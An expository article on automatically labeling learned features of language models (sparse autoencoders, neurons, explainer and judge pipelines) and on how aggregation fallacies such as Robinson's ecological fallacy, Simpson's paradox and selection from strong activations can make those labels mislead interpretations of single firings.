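# Aggregation fallacies in labeling learned features of neural networks

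## How a learned feature gets its label

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A common method splits the network's internal activity into thousands of learned features and gives each one a short label in ordinary language, such as "plural nouns". The label summarizes how the feature behaved across many pieces of text, and people then use it to interpret what the feature is doing in a single sentence. Epidemiologists and social scientists know that drawing conclusions about a single case from a summary of many can lead to error. The best-known form of this error is the ecological fallacy, which is inferring something about individuals from a statistic about their group. How far feature labels run the same risk depends first on what information goes into a label and what is left out.

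### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, called its activation. The activation contains whatever the model has computed about the token so far.

A neuron is a single hidden unit in one of the model's MLP blocks (the feed-forward part of each layer). Neurons are the obvious unit to study because a neuron's activity on a token is one number, but many are hard to describe. Some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

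The leading explanation for neurons that respond to many features has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere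 with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but rare features interfere little because they are seldom active together. A neuron's direction in such a network partly overlaps with those of many features, so the neuron responds a little to each.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they tried to train superposition away. They explain this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each have a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary language-model training therefore favors the mixed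 neuron because its loss is lower.

Researchers are again disputing how mixed neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the classic examples of mixed neurons in image models had ordinary causes, such as architectural faults in the deep layers. The essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. These results are evidence about how sparse the activity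 is, but they don't show whether each neuron has one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for labels because, if it holds widely, much of the mixture of concepts in a polysemantic neuron appears only when someone compares many of its firings, and a single firing usually has little of it.

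### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The field's main response to polysemantic neurons was to stop reading them and to learn better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call SAEs the most widely adopted framework for this purpose. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

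$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$. The feature fires on a token when $f_i$ is above zero, and it then adds its direction to the sum in proportion to $f_i$. Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

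$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term, the sparsity penalty, grows with feature activity and so pushes most strengths to exactly zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE with no such penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but loses more information. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

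The loss has no term for meaning. In the equations, a feature's firings differ only in strength, because its direction $d_i$ is the same whatever the sentence. A label attaches to the index $i$, so it applies to all of the feature's firings or none.

A linear probe works the other way round. A researcher picks a concept, say "this text is in French", collects activations from texts with and without it, and fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

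$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes out near 1 when the concept is present and near 0 when it is absent. With an SAE, researchers find the direction first and name it afterwards; with a probe, they choose the name first and then fit a direction to it. An SAE label can therefore be a bad description of a real regularity in the model's activity. A probe's name is fixed by its training examples, and the doubt is whether the direction tracks that concept or something that merely went along with it in those examples.

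### From firings to a phrase and a score

Kim and colleagues put the usual size of an SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to name by hand, so a language model names them instead. The method began in 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the older GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline for SAE features and illustrates it with a feature that fires in fragments such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

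The pipeline starts by running the model over a corpus and recording when each feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in windows of 256. This step misses anything a feature does on other kinds of text or only after a longer context, and a feature that never fires in the corpus can't get a label. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in this corpus and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a corpus closer to the SAE's own training data, the share that never fired fell to 1%.

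A feature that fires on one token in ten thousand will fire about 1,000 times in such a corpus, and the pipeline then selects 40 examples, each cut to 32 tokens. The simplest rule, which Shu and colleagues call MaxAct, takes the texts on which the feature is most active, and it tends to produce labels narrower than the feature. Paulo and colleagues also drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Under either rule, the pipeline discards most firings and any context beyond the 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect features that depend on longer stretches of text to get poor labels because of this missing context.

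The explainer, a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B), then receives the examples with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed. It is instructed to describe concisely what the examples have in common, and told that if some are uninformative, "you don't need to mention them". The explainer can therefore leave out odd examples. For the feature above, it wrote that the tokens are prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift". This label omits proportions, so a reader can't tell whether returning makes up nearly all of the firings or half of them. It also doesn't cover one of the fragments the explainer saw, "and a return of responsibility", where "return" is a noun.

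A judge tests the phrase. This is another language model call, and the judge sees the label and a set of new texts but no activations. For each text it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 on which it does not. The detection score is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{detection score} = \frac{\text{firing texts recognized} + \text{non-firing texts recognized}}{200}$$

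Guessing scores about 0.5 on detection, and a perfect label scores 1. The sentence-level question is deliberately lenient, because the judge need not find the token. In a companion test, fuzzing, the judge sees each text with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. Among the labels that Paulo and colleagues print, one for third-person feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence scores 0.95 on detection. A much broader one, about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scores 0.68.

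A score of 0.90 on 200 answers means the judge made 20 mistakes. The published score would be the same whether these were ten missed firings and ten false alarms or twenty missed firings that all came from one kind of text. The texts also come from the same sort of material as the examples the label was based on. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that such evaluations stay within one language, although users may apply the labels to any language.

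The procedure also ignores what a feature does to the model's output, since it describes only the inputs on which the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but a description based on its inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic description does not mention John, even though the neuron adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John.

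Finally, the phrase and its score go into a public directory. The best known, Neuronpedia, also shows some of the texts on which each feature fires, so a careful user can check the label against them. Someone who searches the directory by keyword, or passes the labels to another program, gets mostly the phrase. Labeling and scoring are cheap enough to do routinely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about 50 dollars on 540 features. However, Kim and colleagues stress that language models both write and grade the labels, and that no true description exists to compare them with.

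The labels still carry some information. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge given such a description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy contrast, and a label can pass that test while being wrong about similar text. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked a feature of the model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't" but did not fire at all on test sentences with "won't" or "don't".

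### What people do with labels

An auditor looking for hidden behavior in a model cannot read 100,000 features, so they use labels to decide which ones to open. Kim and colleagues designed their checking tool for researchers who inspect features before this kind of work. Circuit diagrams, which trace how some units drive others on the way to an answer, also depend on labels. Without them, a diagram shows only that one numbered unit raised another's activation. This is true of neurons as well as SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through neurons and find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

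Researchers often choose a direction by its label, both for steering (adding the direction to a model's activity to change its output) and for monitoring (watching for the direction to become active). In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for both tasks partly by their automatically generated descriptions. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

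A label summarizes a feature's behavior, but an investigation of a single action uses it as a claim about one moment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehavior by its models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose such an investigation found that a "reasoning" feature had fired. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature, number 14138, that could easily have been given that label. Its strongest examples look like someone thinking aloud, and one of them begins "First, I need to think about the initial stage". But the feature fires on a fixed set of words, including "birds", "eggs", "tax", "students" and "sharing", whatever the surrounding text. These words are common in the set-up of school arithmetic problems, and therefore in text where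 models reason step by step. Under the label "reasoning", a firing on the word "students" would count as evidence that the model was working something out, when it is only evidence that the text contained that word.

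## The ecological fallacy and its counterpart in feature labels

### Robinson's census figures

Social scientists call a statistic "ecological" when it describes groups of people, such as the residents of an area, rather than individuals. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist Robinson objected to the common practice of using such statistics to study why people vote as they do or commit crimes. Researchers correlated percentages for districts because they had no data linking two traits in the same person. The 1930 US census had such data, so Robinson could compute both individual and ecological correlations for the same population and compare them.

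The tables cover 97.3 million people aged ten and over, of whom 3.9 million were illiterate. The illiteracy rate was 16.3% among Black people and 2.7% among white people, and 9.9% among the foreign-born and 3.1% among the native-born. Robinson correlated illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals, then across the percentages for the 48 states, and then across the percentages for the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and a correlation of 1 or −1 means there is a perfect one.

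| Correlation of illiteracy with | Across persons | Across 48 states | Across 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The state correlation for race has the right sign but is almost four times as large as the correlation among individuals. The state correlation for foreign birth has the wrong sign. States with many immigrants had less illiteracy than other states, although immigrants were three times as likely as natives to be illiterate, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the natives were unusually literate. Someone with only the state percentages would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. In 2011 te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state data for the foreign-birth correlation and corrected it to −0.46, which is still negative.

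The psychologist E. L. Thorndike preceded Robinson in 1939 with invented data for twelve districts of a city, which gave each resident an intelligence score and a measure of living space. *The ecologocal fallacy* [sic], an online recomputation, confirms that the two measures are uncorrelated within every district. The correlation is 0.45 across all residents and 0.91 across the twelve district averages.

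Robinson's paper uses only the term "ecological correlations", though some accounts credit Robinson with the name "ecological fallacy" as well. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the name to the sociologist Hanan Selvin's 1958 article on Durkheim's study of suicide. The statisticians Hubert and Wainer give the same origin in a passage that Gelman (2011) quotes in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*.

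### Why the correlations differ

Neither of Robinson's correlations is a miscalculation. They measure different parts of the variation. A person's distance from the national mean has two parts, the distance of the state's mean from the national mean and the distance of the person from the state's mean. To get the covariance of two traits $X$ and $Y$, one multiplies each person's distances on the two traits and averages over everybody. The products that mix a state part with a personal part cancel out, because personal distances sum to zero within each state. This leaves a between-state term and a within-state term:

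$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathrm{Cov}_B(X,Y) + \mathrm{Cov}_W(X,Y)$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let $e_X^2$ be the share of the variance of $X$ that lies between states. The state means then have a standard deviation of $e_X\sigma_X$, and the distances within states have one of $\sqrt{1-e_X^2}\,\sigma_X$. Dividing everything by $\sigma_X\sigma_Y$ gives

$$r = e_X e_Y\, r_B + \sqrt{(1-e_X^2)(1-e_Y^2)}\; r_W$$

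where $r$ is the correlation across persons, $r_B$ the correlation across states (weighted by population) and $r_W$ the correlation within states. Robinson printed the same equation, solved for $r_B$.

Suppose that 10% of the variance in nativity and 10% of the variance in illiteracy lay between states. The equation becomes

$$0.118 = 0.1 \times (-0.526) + 0.9 \times r_W$$

and $r_W$ comes to about 0.19. Within a typical state, then, foreign birth went with illiteracy somewhat more strongly than in the country as a whole. The state correlation looks impressive at −0.526, but it has a weight of only 0.1 and pulls the national figure down by about 0.05. The 10% is an assumption for the sake of the example. The sign of the answer does not depend on it, since a positive $r$ and a negative $r_B$ require a positive $r_W$ whatever the shares are.

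The same equation accounts for Thorndike's numbers. Since $r_W$ is zero, the pooled correlation of 0.45 is the district correlation of 0.91 multiplied by about one half, so about half of the variance lay between districts.

Robinson also explained the gap without algebra. A state's percentages come from the totals of a table, and many different tables have the same totals. New England had 6,702,000 people in the census table, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from 0 to 76,000, so the actual number, about 4,000, could not be worked out from the percentages.

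Correlations across groups also tend to be larger than correlations across persons, as Hubert and Wainer remark. People differ in literacy for many reasons unrelated to race or birthplace, and these differences largely average out over a million people. The effect usually grows with the size of the groups, which is why Robinson's nine divisions give higher figures than the 48 states. Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem.

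### When group figures are a safe guide

In the formula, the group correlation $r_B$ is close to the individual correlation $r$ in two situations. The first is when members of each group are nearly alike, so that nearly all the variance lies between groups. Then $e_X$ and $e_Y$ are near 1 and the within-group term nearly vanishes. The second is when the correlation within groups is as strong as the overall correlation. When the two traits have equal shares of variance between groups, $r_B$ equals $r$ if and only if $r_W$ does too. Robinson thought the second situation rare, because people in the same area resemble each other and correlations within such relatively uniform groups are usually weaker than in the whole population.

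Epidemiologists more often fit a line to disease rates than compute a correlation. For that design Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, gives three conditions that together rule out the bias:

- Within each group, nothing distorts the effect of the exposure: no confounding (a third factor that goes with the exposure and also affects the disease), no selection and no misclassification.
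- Groups with more exposure do not have a higher or lower rate of disease among their unexposed members.
- The exposure adds the same amount of risk in every group, and its effect does not depend on the other risk factors.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a group study may violate all three and still reach the right answer. But group data alone cannot show whether the conditions hold, and a good statistical fit is not evidence that they do. Morgenstern's example is Durkheim's data on religion and suicide in Prussia between 1883 and 1890. Across four groups of provinces, the yearly suicide rate per 100,000 people follows the line $3.66 + 24.0\,X$, where $X$ is the Protestant share of the population. The line accounts for 97% of the variation. Extending it to a province with no Protestants and one with only Protestants gives a Protestant rate 7.6 times that of everyone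 else. Durkheim also had individual-level data on suicide by religion, which showed a Protestant rate only about twice as high. One possible explanation is that Catholics living as a minority among Protestants killed themselves more often than Catholics elsewhere, which would raise the rate in Protestant provinces even if no Protestants there killed themselves.

Conclusions about individuals drawn from group data are still sometimes correct. Idrovo (2011), in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, complains that public health researchers routinely presume a fallacy whenever a study uses group data. His example is radioactive iodine and thyroid cancer in Ukraine, where a large study that followed individuals confirmed the group studies' findings.

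Even a safe step from states to persons stops short of any particular person, since Robinson's correlation "across persons" is still a statistic about 97 million people. Kennaway (1998) calculated how little such a statistic tells about one case. If two traits follow a joint bell curve, their correlation must be at least 0.99 before someone who knows one trait can predict with 95% reliability whether the other is above or below average. The chance of a right guess is

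$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 86% for one of 0.9.

### Simpson's paradox and the individualistic fallacy

In Simpson's paradox, a relation that appears in each of several groups reverses in the combined data. The usual illustration is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The six largest departments together admitted 44.52% of the men who applied and 30.35% of the women, figures that *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses to test a method for attributing such gaps to their sources. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. According to Kurz, the relation between sex and admission falls to about zero when an analysis controls for department. Berkeley is therefore a mild case, in which the relation disappears but does not clearly reverse.

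The full reversal is easy to construct for a learned feature. The invented counts below show the number of texts in which a feature fires, split by whether the text contains step-by-step reasoning.

| Kind of text | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 480 of 800 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| News | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |

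The feature responds to something about arithmetic problems, and most of the reasoning in this corpus happens to be in arithmetic problems. Over all 2,000 texts, the correlation between reasoning and firing is therefore 0.19, and "reasoning" would seem a natural label. Within each of the two kinds of text, however, the feature fires slightly less often when reasoning is present, with a correlation of −0.04.

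In the formula's terms, Simpson's paradox occurs when $r$ and $r_W$ have opposite signs, while the ecological fallacy is mistakenly inferring either of them from $r_B$. The two are closely related, and Kurz treats the ecological fallacy as something of a special case of Simpson's paradox, but they involve different data. Anyone with records of individuals can detect a Simpson reversal by splitting the records into groups, which is impossible with only group averages.

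*De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding such reversals, distinguishes two causes. In the first, an unevenly distributed confounder makes the total show the opposite of what every subgroup shows. The invented feature is an example, and its label is wrong everywhere. In the second, the relation itself differs between subgroups, so only some of them match the total. Such a feature might be associated with reasoning in arithmetic texts and with something else in news texts. Its label would be right for some firings and wrong for others, and changing it to fit the news texts would make it wrong for the arithmetic texts.

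The individualistic fallacy, the opposite of the ecological fallacy, is inferring something about groups from relations among individuals, as if the group had no properties of its own that mattered. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, give the example of tuberculosis. Almost every study that compares people at one point in time finds more tuberculosis among the poor, yet deaths from the disease did not rise when poverty rose steeply in the United States and Europe in the 1930s. They also point out that some risks depend directly on the group. A person's chance of catching a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common the infection is among other people, as well as on the person's own behavior. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyze Robinson's census data, taking state segregation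 laws into account, and warn of both fallacies.

The comparable mistake with features is to name a feature after a single striking firing. Someone who read only the think-aloud example of feature 14138 and called the feature "reasoning" would be generalizing from one member to the whole group. In *Ecological fallacy*, Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025) consider errors in this direction relatively rare in psychology. They may be more common with features, because public directories display a few strong examples for each one.

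### Firings as individuals, features as groups

Robinson's terms apply fairly directly to feature labels. A firing corresponds to a person, and the feature to a state. The label and the detection score both describe the group, as a state's illiteracy rate does. The ecological fallacy would be to assume that a phrase describing a feature's firings as a whole also describes an individual firing.

This is an analogy, and the closest interpretability papers do not draw it. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) try to reproduce Anthropic's SAE results on an open model and ask whether automatically written labels could hide how much a feature's activity depends on context, but they do not compare labels with group statistics. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out what claims different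 kinds of evidence about a network can support, and take their precedents from neuroscience.

An example from psychology is a closer match to feature labels than the census, because each group can be one person and its members the occasions on which that person acts. People who type fast make fewer errors than people who type slowly, since they have practiced more, but each person makes more errors when typing faster. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. The correlation between speed and errors was −0.70 across typists on a single occasion, and around 0.3 within each typist. A feature corresponds to a typist, and its firings correspond to the occasions.

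The analogy is imperfect in several ways. A label is a phrase, and the formula requires numbers. "Plural nouns" may mean that all of the firings are on plural nouns, or most of them, or only the strongest. Someone has to turn the phrase into a yes-or-no question about each text, as in the invented table, before anyone can compute a correlation. A version of the fallacy about proportions fits a bare label better. Hamaker and Hoekstra give the example that if 20% of adults smoke, it doesn't follow that any given adult smokes 20% of the time. They also describe a grammatical slip, documented in published studies by the psychologist Jaan Valsiner, in which researchers report a result about "adolescents" and "mothers" but explain it with a story about "the adolescent" and "the mother". The same slip is easy to make with feature labels. When an explainer's phrase about tokens that "often" indicate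 a return is used in a diagram of one sentence, it becomes the claim that the model is representing a return.

A state's illiteracy rate counts every resident, but an explainer works from perhaps 40 of a feature's firings, and under the most common selection rule these are the strongest ones. Such a label describes the extremes and may be wrong about the feature's firings as a whole. In that case, the error arises before anyone applies the label to a single firing, so it is not the ecological fallacy.

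There is also a reason to expect feature labels to describe individual firings better than census percentages describe individual people. Nobody drew Ohio's borders to group people who were equally literate, but training an SAE sorts activations by direction in the hope that each direction will correspond to one thing. If it does, a feature's firings will be alike in the respect that the label describes. This is the first of the safe situations, and we could safely infer from the feature to a single firing. How far real features fall short of this has to be measured. The Anthropic team that trained early SAEs did not claim to have reached it, and acknowledged in a passage that Ronge and colleagues quote that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

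The biggest difference is in the data available on individual cases. Morgenstern defines a group study as one that lacks data on how the variables combine within each group. Such data are still often missing, and *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* gives this as one reason researchers continue to draw conclusions about individuals from aggregates. Interpretability researchers can list every firing of a feature in a corpus, read the text around it, and rerun the model on an altered sentence. If they rely on a label anyway, they do so to save time, and anyone with doubts about a particular firing can examine it.

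Inspecting individual firings may not settle the question, though. The census recorded whether each person was literate, whereas a firing comes with a token, a strength and the surrounding text, but no record of what it meant for the model's computation. The inspector still has to interpret the firing, often after reading the label.

### Four inferences from a label

Loney and Nagelkerke observe that the term "ecological fallacy" now covers several biases, including confounding, and suspect that this is why authors struggle to define it. For feature labels, a strict definition is more useful, in which the fallacy is applying a statement that is true of a group to a member for which it is false. People use feature labels to make at least four kinds of inference, and only some of them can go wrong in this way.

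Inferring from a feature's label what a single firing means is the ecological fallacy in the strict sense. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times in a corpus, 900 times in news and 100 times in computer code, and the label fits 700 of the news firings and none of the code firings. For a firing picked at random, the label has a 70% chance of being right. A user might forget this and treat the label as certain. A less obvious mistake is to apply the 70% to a firing in code, where the label is never right. The second mistake matters for investigations of misbehavior because investigators pick unusual moments, where the average over a corpus is least likely to apply.

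A label can also be wrong about a single firing for a reason that has little to do with groups. When feature 14138 fires on "students" and an observer reads it as reasoning, the error comes from confounding. The words and the reasoning occur together in the examples, and may well occur together in the sentence under study. An observer could find the mistake by checking texts that contain the words without any reasoning, but not by reading more firings one by one if they all came from arithmetic problems. This confounding is one of the distortions within groups that Morgenstern says can affect any study, whether or not it uses group data.

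An explainer labels a feature from 40 strong firings in English web text, and users then apply the label to weak firings or to firings in Korean text. This is a selection error, like that of a pollster who interviews only people at home during the day. It involves no change of level, because the inference goes from some firings to others. A label could be accurate for each of the 40 examples but wrong for most other firings, and then it would not be true of the feature's firings as a group.

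Researchers who train a new SAE on the same model may want to reuse the labels from an old one, or to assume that a label names something any good dictionary would contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give grounds for caution in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there, while others improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. They also trained SAEs on the feature directions of another SAE and found that features of large dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. Moving a label between dictionaries is thus like applying a statement about states to census divisions. The inference goes from group to group, so it is not an ecological fallacy in the strict sense. Confounding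 can enter when someone matches two features because they fire on the same texts. For example, a feature for courts and a feature for Latin phrases would look alike in a corpus where most of the Latin is in legal documents.

In steering and ablation (switching a unit off), researchers change a model's activity and measure the effect on its output, usually averaged over many prompts. Applying that average to a single prompt is again an ecological fallacy in the strict sense. If a feature raises a score by 10 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 6 on the other half, the average effect is plus 2, but the effect on every individual prompt is either plus 10 or minus 6. Epidemiologists call this variation effect modification, and there is good reason to expect it in networks. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a model partly made up for the loss of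 an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), by an amount that varied between inputs. When Ronge and colleagues steered with SAE features, the results depended on the context as well as on the layer and the steering strength.

The average effect in this inference has to come from an experiment, because a label written only from the texts where a feature fires gives no evidence of that effect. Hu and colleagues distinguish information a system represents from information it uses, and a concept can be readable from a network's activity without affecting its output. Someone who sees the label "deception" on a feature and concludes that the feature makes the model deceive is inferring cause from correlation, and would need an intervention to justify that conclusion even for the average prompt.

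## Labels written from a selected sample of activations

Before an explainer labels a feature, the pipeline records the feature's activations on only one corpus and often shows the explainer only the strongest of them. Researchers have begun to measure the errors that these two selections cause.

### A feature with many weak firings

The effect of choosing strong examples depends on what share of a feature's firings are strong. In the invented example below, a feature fires 10,000 times in a corpus, and someone has checked every firing against the label.

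| Stratum | Firings | Mean strength | Share that fits the label | Firings that fit | Total activation | Activation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 10 | 95% | 475 | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 3 | 60% | 1,500 | 7,500 | 4,500 |
| Weak | 7,000 | 0.5 | 15% | 1,050 | 3,500 | 525 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.6 | 30% | 3,025 | 16,000 | 9,775 |

The label fits 30% of the firings but 61% of the total activation (9,775 out of 16,000), assuming that within each stratum the firings that fit are as strong on average as those that don't. Both figures come from one formula:

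$$\text{share that fits} = \frac{\sum_s n_s\, w_s\, a_s}{\sum_s n_s\, w_s}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of firings in stratum $s$, $a_s$ is the share of them that fit the label, and $w_s$ is the weight of a single firing. A weight of 1 gives 30%, and a weight equal to the mean strength gives 61%. If an explainer is given the 40 strongest firings, about 38 of them will fit the label. If it is given 40 random firings instead, only about 12 will fit, and it will probably write a different label.

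The right weighting depends on the use. The 30% figure suits someone who knows only that the feature fired. But the strength of a firing is always available, so the figure for its stratum is better. The label is almost certainly correct for a strong firing and probably wrong for a weak one.

Weighting by strength suits questions about the feature's overall contribution to the model's activity, because the decoder adds the feature's direction in proportion to its strength. Squared strength is a more natural weight for estimating how much reconstruction error deleting the feature would cause, because the SAE's loss counts squared errors. Squaring raises the share to about 83% if every firing has the mean strength of its stratum. All strength weightings assume that stronger firings matter more to the rest of the network. This is plausible on average, but a weak firing could still change the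 model's output when the top options are nearly tied.

Monitoring requires a cut-off for how strong a firing must be to trigger an alarm. An alarm that goes off only for strong firings would be right 95% of the time but would catch only 475 of the 3,025 firings that fit the label, or 16%. An alarm that also goes off for medium firings would catch 65% of the firings that fit, but about a third of its alarms would be false. In steering, the researcher sets the feature's strength, usually to a high value, so the strong firings are the most relevant. However, they are evidence about the feature's inputs, not its effect on the output.

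### How accuracy changes with strength

Real features show the same pattern, though published measurements seldom give a full breakdown like the one in the table. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a feature's description matched the text at many of its firings, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The match got worse as activation weakened. They chose four features for their straightforward interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain sciences, so a typical feature could well do worse.

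*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows two features whose weaker firings differ in subject from their strongest. The first fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, such as "bombs" in a sentence about building atomic bombs, and more weakly on text about international conflict more broadly, such as "troops" in a sentence about Afghanistan and Iraq. A broader label would cover both ranges. The second feature fires most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker firings still involve spacecraft, but one is on "enterprise" in a text about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. The link there appears to be a word rather than a topic, so a broader label about space travel would still be wrong about the carrier.

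Sometimes a feature's weak activations have no evident pattern. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature of the small model SmolLM2-135M that, in the top 70% of its activation range, fires inside the documentation strings of Python code. Below that range, it fires in many different contexts. Its automatic label, about special characters and symbols "used for various purposes", mentions neither Python nor documentation.

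Quirke and colleagues also tried to eliminate weak firings by training dictionaries in which a feature's strength could only be 0 or 1. They used both SAEs and transcoders (a variant that predicts the output of an MLP block from its input). When every feature counted equally, the labels of these binary features scored better than those of ordinary features. When features were weighted by how often they fired, the labels of ordinary features scored slightly better. The binary dictionaries contained some features that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. In one layer, the most frequent of these fired on more than half of all tokens, while no ordinary feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features had taken on the information usually found in weak firings, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, removing weak firings moves the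 uninterpretable activity into other features without reducing it.

Paulo and colleagues scored labels separately for each tenth of the activation range. Accuracy dropped toward the weak end whichever examples the explainer was given, but it dropped faster when the explainer was given only the strongest. Labels written from the strongest examples were better for ruling out texts on which the feature did not fire. Labels written from examples at every level of strength, a form of stratified sampling, identified more of the firings and had higher average scores, but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

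Paulo and colleagues point out that they would have missed the drop if they had scored the labels on the strongest firings alone. This closely resembles spectrum bias in medicine, though these papers do not make the comparison. When researchers evaluate a diagnostic test on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers, it looks more accurate than it will be on the mild and doubtful cases doctors see in practice. Strong firings are similarly easy to tell apart from random text.

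### Text written to fit a label

The measurements so far test whether the label fits the text on which the feature fires. Another test is to write new text that fits the label and see whether the feature fires. The two tests can give very different results. If a feature for the word "Paris" is labeled "text about cities", the label fits nearly every firing, but most text about cities doesn't activate the feature.

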